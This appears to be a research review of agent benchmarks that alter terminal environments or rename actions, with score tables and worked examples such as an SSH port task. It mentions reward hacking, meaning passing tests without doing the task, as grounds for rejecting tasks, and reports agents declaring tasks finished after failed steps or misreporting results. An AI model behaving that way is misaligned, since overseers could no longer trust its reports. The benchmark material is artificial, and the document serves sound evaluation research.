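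5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times, and at least one attempt must pass.
6. GPT-5.5 reads the new trajectories step by step. AGNI keeps the task only if every passing attempt adapted to the change and no attempt shows reward hacking, which means trying to satisfy the tests without doing the task. One attempt at reward hacking is enough for rejection, even if it fails.

The fourth step requires that the old reference solution S fail the test script G in the altered environment E′ and that the adapted solution S′ pass it, or G(S, E′) = 0 and G(S′, E′) = 1. These conditions are easy to check automatically, but they cover only two solutions. A change might break a detail that S happens to use while other familiar approaches still work. The last step helps to catch this, because an attempt that passed using a familiar approach would show no sign of adapting.

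The categories in the third step are the four kinds of change mentioned earlier, which Singh and colleagues call dimensions.

| Dimension | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What information is present, and where | Decoy files, leftovers from earlier work, renamed inputs |
| Control | How the agent can act | Missing or substituted tools, different command syntax |
| Constraints | What the agent is allowed or able to do | Permissions, disk space, network access |
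| Dynamics | How the system responds to an action | Software versions, defaults, sort order, time zone |

The boundaries between the dimensions are loose. For example, a wrapper that blocks `nohup` changes which tools work, but an agent could also interpret it as a missing permission. The dimensions still help add variety because AGNI alternates between them when choosing which proposals to build.

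The assumptions come from GPT-5.5's attempts, so other models might not share them. Singh and colleagues checked this by counting how often seven models, including GPT-5.5, used the part of the system that had changed. The models used it in 90.7–99.0% of attempts at the altered tasks, and at most 2.7% of any model's successful attempts avoided it. But the models used the same parts about as often in the original environments. The check therefore shows that the changes affect commonly used tools and files, but not that each change disrupts every model's plan.

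The selection steps also affect how hard the tasks are. AGNI discards any change if GPT-5.5 fails all eight attempts at the task, so the hardest changes are missing. Its instructions also call for changes that measurably lower the scores of weaker or less careful agents, which tends to exclude easy ones. The average score drop on AGNI's tasks therefore measures the effect of disruptive changes that GPT-5.5 can overcome, and may be quite different from the effect of an ordinary software update.

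GPT-5.5 designed the 345 changes in the final evaluation sets and also rated their realism, once each. It gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly the condition could arise in practice, and 87% at least 4 for how faithfully the environment reproduced it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that relying on language models in this way may introduce biases that their checks miss. Under their rating instructions, a wrapper that reacts to a single exact command generally counts as a crude or simplified imitation of a real fault, so the `nohup` sketch above, which reacts only to the word "server", might not score well.

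### An SSH task in three versions

Suppose the original version of a task runs in an Ubuntu 22.04 container. The agent is told to move the SSH server from port 22 to port 2233 so that the change survives a restart. The test script restarts the service, then checks that SSH answers on port 2233 and that port 22 is closed. The older way of setting the SSH port still works on Ubuntu 22.04, so the agent can pass by editing the Port line in `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` and running `service ssh restart`.

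For the altered version, the builder copies the configuration file to `/srv/ssh/sshd_config` and puts this line in `/etc/default/ssh`, which holds the server's startup options:

```
SSHD_OPTS="-f /srv/ssh/sshd_config"
```

The `-f` option makes the server read the new file, and the old file stays where it was. An agent that uses the usual fix gets no error, but SSH remains on port 22. It can find the new path in the list of running processes, which shows the server's startup options. It can then edit the new file, or remove the `-f` option so that the server reads the old one again. Starting a second server by hand on port 2233 would not pass, because the first would keep port 22 open.

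This design could fail because Ubuntu's standard SSH configuration begins with an Include line, which loads any extra files in `/etc/ssh/sshd_config.d/`. If the builder copies the configuration file without removing that line, an agent that habitually puts its settings in that directory will pass without noticing any change. Running the old reference solution would not reveal the problem, because that solution edits the main file. The builder has to think of the other familiar ways to set the port, or find them in agents' trajectories, and test those too.

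The third version uses the altered container and discloses the change. Singh and colleagues add a note of two to six sentences to the instruction. The note must not suggest a fix or an alternative path. For the SSH task, it might say, "The SSH server on this machine does not use `/etc/ssh/sshd_config`. Editing that file has no effect on the running service." Giving the new file's location would also describe the change, but it would nearly give away the answer. Two builders could reasonably word this note differently and get different results.

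The following counts are invented. One agent attempts each version 20 times.

| Version | Successes | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Altered, undisclosed | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Altered, disclosed | 15 of 20 | 75% |

These scores give the adaptation gap and the disclosure gain. Singh and colleagues divide the gain by the gap to get a third measure, the recovery fraction:

adaptation gap = 90 − 45 = 45 points

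disclosure gain = 75 − 45 = 30 points

recovery fraction = 30 / 45 = 0.67

Telling the agent about the change therefore recovers about two-thirds of the lost performance. The agent still loses the other 15 points even when it knows that the old file has no effect. It might, for example, fail to find the new file or edit it incorrectly.

Twenty attempts are too few for precise estimates. By the usual approximation, the 95% margin of error is about 25 points on the adaptation gap and 29 points on the disclosure gain, so the true gain could be close to zero. The recovery fraction is even less certain because it divides one uncertain number by another, and it isn't useful when the gap is very small. For example, a gap of 2 points and a gain of 3 would give a fraction of 1.5. Singh and colleagues ran each model five times on each task, so their averages over many tasks are much steadier than the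 results for any one task.

The adaptation gap also depends on the agent's original score. An agent that falls from 90% to 45% has a gap of 45 points, while one that falls from 20% to 10% has a gap of 10, although both lost half of their successes. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reading the gap alongside the two scores. When sorting tasks by difficulty, they divide the gap by the original score, which gives 0.5 for both agents.

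### When the harness changes the command

The harness can also alter a command before the shell reads it. A correct command may then fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model or the altered environment. Suppose a harness inserts each command into `bash -c "..."` without protecting the quotation marks inside it, and the agent sends this command to search a log:

```
grep "disk full" log.txt
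```

The harness produces `bash -c "grep "disk full" log.txt"`. The quotation mark before "disk" closes the one the harness opened, so the new shell runs only `grep disk`, which never opens `log.txt`. The agent may conclude that the log contains no such message.

To measure how much damage such a layer can do, Li and colleagues saved each model's commands and ran them twice, once directly and once through the layer. Because the commands were identical, any difference in success had to come from the layer. Success fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 94.6% to 30.4%. When the researchers told the model about the layer and let it write new commands, it reached 91.1%. The model was compensating for the layer, so comparing only 94.6% with 91.1% would understate the layer's effect. Two of the eight configurations did not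 improve when told about the layer.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, looked for the same kind of damage in real use. On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the commands with features likely to cause trouble, such as double backslashes or very long text. On Linux, where researchers usually run terminal tests, commands arrived intact when the harness passed each one to Bash as a single argument. These included all 161,214 commands in one set of recorded calls from OpenAI's Codex. The Linux problems came from harnesses that processed the command further before Bash read it.

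One of these harnesses is Terminus-2, which Singh and colleagues used in AGNI and in their evaluation. It types commands into an interactive Bash session, where the Tab key completes file names and an exclamation mark followed by a letter can recall an earlier command. A Makefile typed this way can lose the tabs that normally begin its command lines, and running a line of Python that contains `{name!r}` inside double quotes can produce the error "event not found". Yang and colleagues found 245 batches of keystrokes with a tab or a risky exclamation mark in public runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness. When they retyped the batches, 186 changed. These 186 came from 137 of 4,356 scored attempts, or about 3%.

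This is too rare to explain a large adaptation gap. The original and altered versions also use the same harness, so some of the damage cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. It won't cancel out completely if the altered task requires more complicated commands. For example, an agent can count errors in ordinary logs with `grep`, but for UTF-16 logs it may write a short Python program inside quotation marks, which the harness is more likely to damage. If the agent then fails because of that damage, it would look as if it had failed to adapt.

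Error messages can mislead both the agent and the researcher. In Yang and colleagues' study, 426 Windows commands ended in a Bash or Python parsing error. In 306 of these cases, the agent wrote a valid command and something changed it before it reached the program, but the message attributed the error to the agent's text. An agent that resends the same correct command after such an error might appear to be repeating a fix that doesn't work.

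To find out what Bash receives, Yang and colleagues used a variable called BASH_ENV. When Bash starts in order to run a single command string, it first reads the file that BASH_ENV names. A builder can put these lines in that file:

```
printf '%s' "$BASH_EXECUTION_STRING" > /tmp/received
exit
```

The first line saves the command string as Bash received it, and the second exits before Bash can run it. The builder can compare the saved text with what the model sent. Different texts can have the same meaning in Bash, as `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` do, so Yang and colleagues compared how Bash parsed them. A plain text comparison wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged commands as changed.

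Interactive Bash sessions don't read BASH_ENV, so this method doesn't work for Terminus-2. A simple alternative is to have the harness write text containing tabs, quotation marks and exclamation marks to a file, then compare the file with the original. Another check is to send the adapted solution through the harness one command at a time. If the solution works as a script inside the container but fails this way, the harness is probably at fault. AGNI's fifth step gives some protection because GPT-5.5's successful attempt has to go through Terminus-2. Bin and colleagues call for researchers to report the harness and runtime conditions with their results, which would also help others spot such problems.

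### Commands that contradict their names

The most direct test of a memorized habit would give familiar commands opposite meanings. For example, `head`, which normally prints the start of a file, could print the end, and `tail` could print the start. No published benchmark seems to do this systematically for shell commands. The closest test so far swapped `len` and `print` in Python, but it used single questions and gave the model no system to explore.

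Several related tests change names without giving familiar names new behaviors. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replaces tool and argument names, rewords the tools' descriptions, and adds decoy tools with similar names, but the renamed tools still work as before. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) comes closer by scrambling command names, so that an agent has to discover what each command does. In one setting, the links between names and behaviors also drift. But a scrambled name has no familiar meaning for the agent to overcome, and when a link drifts, the agent has to give up something it learned during the test rather than a habit from training.

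Swapping `head` and `tail` would be easy with two wrapper scripts on PATH. The agent could discover the swap by trying either command on a short file, and could still run the originals by their full paths. The main difficulty is that installation scripts and the test script may use the same commands, so the builder would have to limit the swap to the agent's own session and give the test script a normal PATH. Pairs that include a destructive command, such as `ls` and `rm`, would be a poor choice because the agent could delete files it needs before it could notice the swap.

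Such a test would also be unrealistic. No ordinary update makes `head` print the end of a file, and AGNI's rating scale gives its lowest plausibility score to conditions that are implausible or exist only for the test. But its lack of realism would make the swap useful for studying recall, because training text is unlikely to contain a fix for it.

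## How much do agents lose when the environment has changed and nobody tells them?

When Singh and colleagues tested seven models on the tasks AGNI had built, an undisclosed change lowered agents' success by 16.5 to 30.7 percentage points on average, depending on the set of tasks. They used 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, with 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each attempt could last up to 32 turns, each made up of one model response and the output it received.

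The models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B), Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, xAI (Grok) and Mistral. The table gives each adaptation gap in points, followed in brackets by pass@1 in the original and altered environments. A few gaps are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
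| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
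| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

Every model did worse in the altered environments on all three sets. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest drop, on Endless Terminals, where it went from passing more than three-quarters of its attempts to passing fewer than a third.

Terminal-Bench 2 has the smallest average gap, partly because the weaker models' original scores there were already low. Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 had similar gaps, at 14.3 and 12.4 points, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two-thirds of its successes and Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth. As a share of the original score, the average loss was 37% on Endless Terminals, 41% on TB-Lite and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.

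### High scores with large gaps

GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best original score on Endless Terminals, five points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the altered environments it was 12 points behind. It also fell behind on Terminal-Bench 2, going from about 10 points ahead to about 7 behind.

This can happen because an original task mostly tests whether a model has a plan that works under the usual conditions. Both models had one for about nine in ten of the Endless Terminals tasks, so how they respond when a plan fails has little effect on their original scores. In the altered environments the plan fails nearly every time, so differences in how the models respond can decide the result.

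A model's original score still roughly predicts its altered score. On all three sets, the four models with the best original scores also had the four best altered scores. Singh and colleagues give a second example of a reversal. GPT-OSS-120B beat Grok-4.20 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but lost to it on the altered ones. This reversal did not occur on the other two sets.

### More reasoning before each command

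The models in the main table ran at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini used high reasoning effort, Kimi-2.6 and GPT-OSS-120B used their defaults (roughly medium), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning. Grok-4.20's large gap might therefore shrink with extended reasoning, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals even without it.

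Singh and colleagues varied the effort for three models on the Endless Terminals tasks. The table again gives the gap first and the two scores in brackets.

| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 44.0 (85.4 → 41.5) | 37.6 (91.4 → 53.8) | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 52.8 (75.0 → 22.2) | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 48.9 (84.2 → 35.3) |
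| Kimi-2.6 | 17.6 (83.0 → 65.5) | 17.4 (90.1 → 72.7) | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 21.0 (91.8 → 70.8) |

Going from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9 points on the original tasks and by 20 on the altered ones. In 2023, by contrast, working step by step helped GPT-4 more in ordinary Python than in ThonPy. Extra reasoning may have helped GPT-5.4-mini more on the altered tasks because an agent at a terminal gets new evidence to think about after each command.

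GPT-OSS-120B gained 13 points on the altered tasks but also 9 on the original ones, so the gap between the two barely moved. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and lost 4 points on the altered tasks at high effort. Singh and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that too much reasoning can lower accuracy. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response could also have cut off some of the longer reasoning.

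Differences between models were often larger than differences between settings. With no reasoning, Kimi-2.6 passed 65.5% of its attempts at the altered tasks, a higher rate than GPT-5.4-mini at high effort, even though GPT-5.4-mini scored 11.5 points higher on the original tasks.

### When the instruction states the change

All the models tested did better on the altered Endless Terminals tasks when the instruction stated what had changed. The recovery fraction averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. At the average recovery fraction, a model with the average gap of 30.7 points would regain about 22 points and still lose about 9.

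The note identifies the altered component and explains how it behaves, which is most of the diagnosis, so this result does not by itself show that agents mostly fail to see the change. An agent can see a problem and still need that explanation. In one failed attempt at the TAR_OPTIONS task, GPT-5.4-mini saw the unwanted `raw/` in front of the file names, ran the same `tar` command again and stopped with the problem unsolved. A note about the setting would have explained where the prefix came from. The agent also reads the note before it starts, so it can plan around the change instead of having to abandon a plan partway through.

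### Where attempts fail

To find out where agents went wrong without the note, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the attempts at altered Endless Terminals tasks. An agent *recognizes* the change when it treats a result as unexpected, *diagnoses* it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a fix, and *revises* its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached each stage, followed by pass@1.

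| Model | Recognized | Diagnosed | Revised | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 47.1 | 35.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized that something was wrong about equally often, but Grok-4.20's rate fell nearly 25 points between recognition and diagnosis, compared with 2 points for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20's rate fell another 12 points after it got past the obstacle, so some of its failures must have come from other parts of the task. It also failed 28% of its attempts at the original versions.

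GPT-5.5 seldom failed once it had recognized a problem, so most of its failures probably happened before that point. In one task, for example, an environment variable overrides a web service's database setting. In a failed attempt, GPT-5.5 built the service, checked that the output file existed and finished without starting the service. The error appeared only when the test script launched it. In a successful attempt, GPT-5.5 launched the service itself, read the error and found the variable.

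An agent can notice a problem and still fail, as GPT-5.5 did in one attempt at the UTF-16 log task. It had to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO and save the counts in a CSV file. It searched the logs with `grep`, got zero for all three words and noted that this was suspicious. It then ran more `grep` searches, which also returned zero because of the encoding. GPT-5.5 took the repeated zeros as confirmation and reported that the words did not appear in the logs.

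GPT-5.4-mini also got zeros at first on the same task. It then used Python to inspect a file's raw bytes and found the marker that identifies UTF-16 text. It decoded the logs, counted again, reported 4, 3 and 8, and passed all three tests. The weaker model succeeded here because it tested a different explanation, while GPT-5.5 kept repeating a check that could only give the same answer. One pair of attempts can't show how often either model behaves this way.

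Repetition was more common among the models with larger gaps. GPT-5.5 repeated a failed method, or a superficial variant of it, in 9.8% of its attempts, compared with 40.7% for Grok-4.20. GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 15.2%, but after one repeat, its next step was another repeat 50% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This may help explain why GPT-5.4-mini had a large gap despite doing so well on the original tasks.

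GPT-5.4-mini got stuck in one attempt at the task with the blocked `nohup` and recovered in another. In the first, it saw "Operation not permitted" but kept trying launch commands that used `nohup`. In the other, it read the launch log, started the server without `nohup` and checked that it responded. Because the same model can do either on the same task, a single attempt is weak evidence of what it can do.

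Some agents stopped too soon. The three models with the smallest gaps on Endless Terminals (GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) declared the task finished right after a failed or only partly successful step in 11–14% of attempts, compared with 16–31% for the other four. Those three models also used 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on original ones, while GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3 used less than one extra turn.

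Agents also passed less often when they revised their strategy without first working out the cause of the problem. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the attempts in which it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, but only 20% of those in which it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. The diagnosis may not have caused the success, since a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

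The labels have weaknesses. GPT-5.5 labeled every model's attempts, including its own, and was told what had changed and whether each attempt had passed. It was instructed to judge the stages before success by visible evidence, but a model that writes less about its reasoning could still be credited with recognition and diagnosis less often.

### How much of the gap comes from selection?

AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, which favors GPT-5.5 in comparisons with the other six models. GPT-5.5's 88.8% on the original Terminal-Bench 2 tasks is therefore a score on tasks it had already solved at least once, not on the full benchmark. AGNI excludes any tasks that other models could solve but GPT-5.5 could not.

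AGNI also left out most changes that would not have lowered an agent's score, which raises the average gap. In a further round of selection, Singh and colleagues cut 892 candidate pairs to the final 345. They sorted the candidates by the difficulty of the original task, the relative drop caused by the change, two ratings of realism and the kind of mechanism, then sampled across combinations of these categories. This would raise the average gap if most candidates caused small drops, because the sample would contain a larger share of large ones, but it could lower the gap if most caused large drops. Scores for all 892 pairs would be needed to tell which happened.

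The sorting used scores from GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the seven models tested, and from a weaker model, Ministral-14B. Some changes will have caused large drops in GPT-5.4-mini's scores because of how that particular model tends to act. If the sampling gave extra weight to those changes, it would exaggerate GPT-5.4-mini's gap more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's or Kimi-2.6's. The reversal in their rankings may be real, but this possible bias weakens the evidence for it.

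AGNI could also keep up to eight altered versions of one original task, so the 345 pairs may represent far fewer independent tasks. Differences of two or three points between models, such as Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Endless Terminals, could easily be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B's loss of nearly 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although a different selection of changes might have produced a much smaller loss.

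### An experiment with little or no loss

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, found no significant loss when they took away specialized command-line utilities that their agents had often used. They had the agents try to reproduce 100 known bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, first with the utilities and then without them. The agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max went from 56 successes to 46 (p = 0.20), and the one using GPT-5.1 Codex went from 47 to 50 (p = 0.78). A p-value of 0.20 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five.

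This is evidence that agents are not helpless without their usual commands. It is weaker evidence against AGNI's results, because Pu and colleagues told the agents not to use the utilities. The agents did not have to discover the restriction or work out why a command had failed, so the closest comparison is with AGNI's disclosed tasks. The average model would still have lost about 9 points on those tasks, close to the 10 that GPT-5.1 Codex Max lost.

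With 100 cases in each condition, the margin of error on each difference is about 14 points. The true effect on GPT-5.1 Codex Max could be anything from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 4. Rerunning it with no changes gave 52 successes instead of 56, so some variation is normal. The experiment can rule out a loss as large as GPT-OSS-120B's on Endless Terminals, but it can't show that removing the utilities had no effect.

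### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published AGNI scores for models released since September 2026. Two papers from October 2026 test models newer than those in AGNI, but in other kinds of altered environments.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) compares ten frontier models on original and altered versions of 50 tasks, half from each of two task sets, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. All the models used the same harness, and each altered task differed from the original in one respect. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Those losses are smaller than the 29–41% in AGNI's three sets, but the tasks and changes differ too much from AGNI's to attribute the smaller losses to the newer models.

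The results support the point about original scores even without GPT-5.4-mini. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, yet Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much when the tasks changed. How much a model lost also varied with the kind of work. Kimi-K3 lost the least of the ten models on APEX-Agents but ranked in the middle on Toolathlon.

The other test is further from ordinary software. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of cases from an invented job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. For each case, the agent chose one of four actions, and a hidden rule determined which was best. The agent could also try cases of its own to learn the rule. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. A new factor replaced one that had mattered, and a third factor began to count in the opposite direction.

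The eight models included GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest overall with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. Two of the smaller models had learned too little before the change for their scores to fall much. The other six dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change. By the last two batches they had partly recovered, but were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

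Without the rule change, the average score over a whole run was only 6.2 points higher, partly because a whole run includes the cases before the change. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14.7 points higher without the change, while GPT-6 Sol's score hardly rose. Wang and colleagues say this is because GPT-6 Sol was already scoring close to what it could manage with a fixed rule, but that is hard to reconcile with the lasting drop they report for all six models.

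Agents found it easier to notice that a new factor mattered than that an old one had reversed. They identified the new factor but missed the reversal in 17.7% of runs, and caught the reversal but missed the new factor in only 4.1%. A reversed factor resembles a redefined command because the name stays the same but the meaning changes.

The agents had learned the old rule during the same run, so a memorized fix from training cannot explain the drop when the rule changed. They kept using what had recently worked. An agent in one of AGNI's environments can do this too, for example by repeating a command that succeeded a few turns earlier, so some of AGNI's gap may not come from what the models memorized in training.

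## What happens when commands are renamed but still do the same things?

An agent may fail one of AGNI's tasks because it keeps to a familiar method or because it cannot work out a new one. Renaming a command helps separate these explanations because the agent has no new behavior to learn. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 test environments. Some models lost nearly all of their score, and most of these had learned from recordings of another model doing similar tasks.

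### Changing only the name

The method, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), puts a small program between the agent and the environment. The program replaces the action names with new ones in the instructions and in everything the environment sends back. When the agent uses a new name, the program translates it into the old one and passes it on, so the environment runs unmodified. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error.

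Each environment has two renamed versions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent normally finds products with `search` and selects things with `click`. One version replaces these commands with synonyms, such as `find` and `press`, which several reviewers checked for equivalent meaning. The other uses meaningless symbols, `z1` and `z2`. The instructions list the new names and still explain what each action does.

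An agent that knows how to use the shop can therefore keep its whole plan. It doesn't have to discover the change, and each action still has the effect it expects. If it fails anyway, a likely reason is that it still relies on the old names.

Odd wording could also be a reason, because it can make a task harder to follow. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the program also replaces ordinary words in the instructions, producing sentences such as "You can z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment." Google's small Gemma 3 4B model fell from 42 to 24 in this game with symbols, but scored 43 with synonyms. Gu and colleagues therefore needed to compare models that were likely to depend on the old names with models that weren't.

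### Training on recorded attempts

A common way to improve an agent is to train it to reproduce the recorded trajectories of a stronger model attempting many tasks. Gu and colleagues call this trajectory-SFT (supervised fine-tuning). The agent may learn what each action does, or only that the word `click` tends to come next. If the test uses the same action names as the recordings, the agent gets the same score either way.

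The table shows two of the six environments from AgentBench, an existing set of agent tests. The last four models had trained on recordings from AgentBench environments, and the first three had not.

| Model | WebShop, original names | Synonyms | Symbols | OperatingSystem, original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 34.0 | 34.7 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 | 21.5 | 22.2 | 6.94 |
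| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | 29.9 | 29.2 | 28.5 |
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 9.03 | 6.25 | 4.17 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 | 14.6 | 6.99 | 6.94 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 | 22.2 | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| AgentFLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 | 6.25 | 9.72 | 6.94 |

The three AgentLM models had the highest WebShop scores in the table with the original command names, but all three scored below 5 after two words were changed.

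GPT-5-mini had not been trained on the recordings, but its score still fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when symbols replaced the command names. In a separate version of WebShop from AgentGym, the second set of tests, its score dropped from 21.9 to about 7 with either kind of new name. It never used an old name in that version, so something else must have lowered its score.

AgentFLAN was often less affected than the AgentLM models. Its developers had tried to separate following a format from reasoning during training, and Gu and colleagues note that this is consistent with the result but doesn't prove the cause. In some environments, AgentFLAN's scores also couldn't fall much, because they started at 0 on household tasks and 2.5 on questions about a knowledge graph. It still lost most of its score on WebShop.

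Much of the contrast comes from WebShop. In the other five AgentBench environments, AgentLM-7b lost an average of 2.0 points, AgentLM-14b lost 7.6 and AgentLM-70b lost 12.4, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5-mini and 2.5 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 gained 4.4. AgentLM-70b's average includes a second large drop, from 42 to 2 on database tasks when synonyms replaced the command names. The two smaller AgentLM models lost no points on those tasks.

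In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) repeated the WebShop test with AgentLM-7B. Renaming the actions with synonyms lowered its score from 78.9 to 5.5. But the model scored 75.7 when a translating program gave the actions neutral identifiers, so meaningless names alone are not enough to cause the collapse. PIPE's symbols are much like these identifiers, yet the model scored only 2.4 with them. The original scores also differ between the two studies, so their set-ups must differ in more than the names.

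### The same models before and after training

GPT-5-mini and AgentLM differ in many ways besides the recordings. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning four models themselves and testing each one before and after. The table shows the change in score due to training, in points, for two of the ten environments. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, and SciWorld has simulated science experiments.

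| Environment | Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Gemma 3 4B | +23.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 3 12B | +23.5 | +6.5 | −14.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-14B | +4.5 | −5.0 | −9.0 |
| SciWorld | Gemma 3 4B | +33.9 | +11.1 | +9.5 |
| SciWorld | Gemma 3 12B | +46.0 | +21.4 | +20.8 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3-8B | +26.1 | +11.8 | +8.7 |
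| SciWorld | Qwen3-14B | +26.6 | +14.3 | +4.2 |

In SciWorld, roughly a third to a half of the improvement from training remained when commands were replaced with synonyms, so the models had learned something that did not depend on the names. In ALFWorld, training made both Qwen models slightly better with the old names but clearly worse with new ones, so someone who looked only at the usual score would have concluded that training had helped.

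Results were much better on AgentGym's version of WebShop. Training raised the four models' scores from 10–28 points to 86–89, and most of the gain remained after renaming. Qwen3-14B, for example, still scored 84.0 with synonyms and 81.8 with symbols. The AgentGym data included 3,930 recorded attempts at WebShop, compared with 351 in AgentLM's training data.

Gu and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to learn what actions do when it has many examples of a few actions, and more likely to memorize names when it has few examples of many actions. SciWorld, with 26 actions, fits this account. The weather environment doesn't. It has 19 actions and only 311 recorded attempts, yet the trained models almost never used old names there, though it has only 20 test tasks. AgentLM also uses Llama 2, an older model than Qwen3 or Gemma 3, so the number of recordings may not explain its collapse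 on WebShop.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training the same Qwen model to use tools. One version learned by copying demonstrations, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for success. When random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D` replaced the tool names, the version that had copied demonstrations made more invalid calls and lost more accuracy. The effect of renaming therefore seems to depend on how a model is trained, as well as on how much.

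### The operating-system tasks

OperatingSystem is the closest of the 16 environments to ordinary shell work. The agent gets a terminal on an Ubuntu system and 144 tasks, such as managing files and permissions. PIPE renames only `bash`, `finish` and `answer`, the three words the agent uses to indicate whether it is running a command, ending the task or giving an answer. Shell commands such as `ls` keep their names, so the test measures attachment to the labels around a command and provides little evidence about attachment to the command itself.

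AgentLM-14b solved 21 of the tasks with the original labels and 10 with either set of new ones. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, almost as large as the difference. AgentLM-70b's score fell 8 points with synonyms but less than 1 with symbols.

GPT-4o-mini's score fell the most, from 31 solved tasks with the original labels to 10 with symbols, although it had not been trained on the recordings. GPT-3.5, also untrained on them, solved 14 more tasks with symbols than with the original labels. On these tasks, the contrast between models with and without the training is weak.

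### Agents that keep using the old names

In one WebShop attempt, the agent had to buy a men's dress shirt, and the instructions listed `find` and `press` as the valid actions. The agent tried `click[delft]` and got the reply "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead." It then tried `click[xx-large]` and got the same reply.

An ALFWorld agent did the same with `go to`, which had been renamed `navigate to`. It tried `go to` with a desk, read an error message containing the right action, and then tried `go to` again with a drawer. In both cases the agent only had to copy a word from the error message, which is a much easier fix than any in AGNI's tasks.

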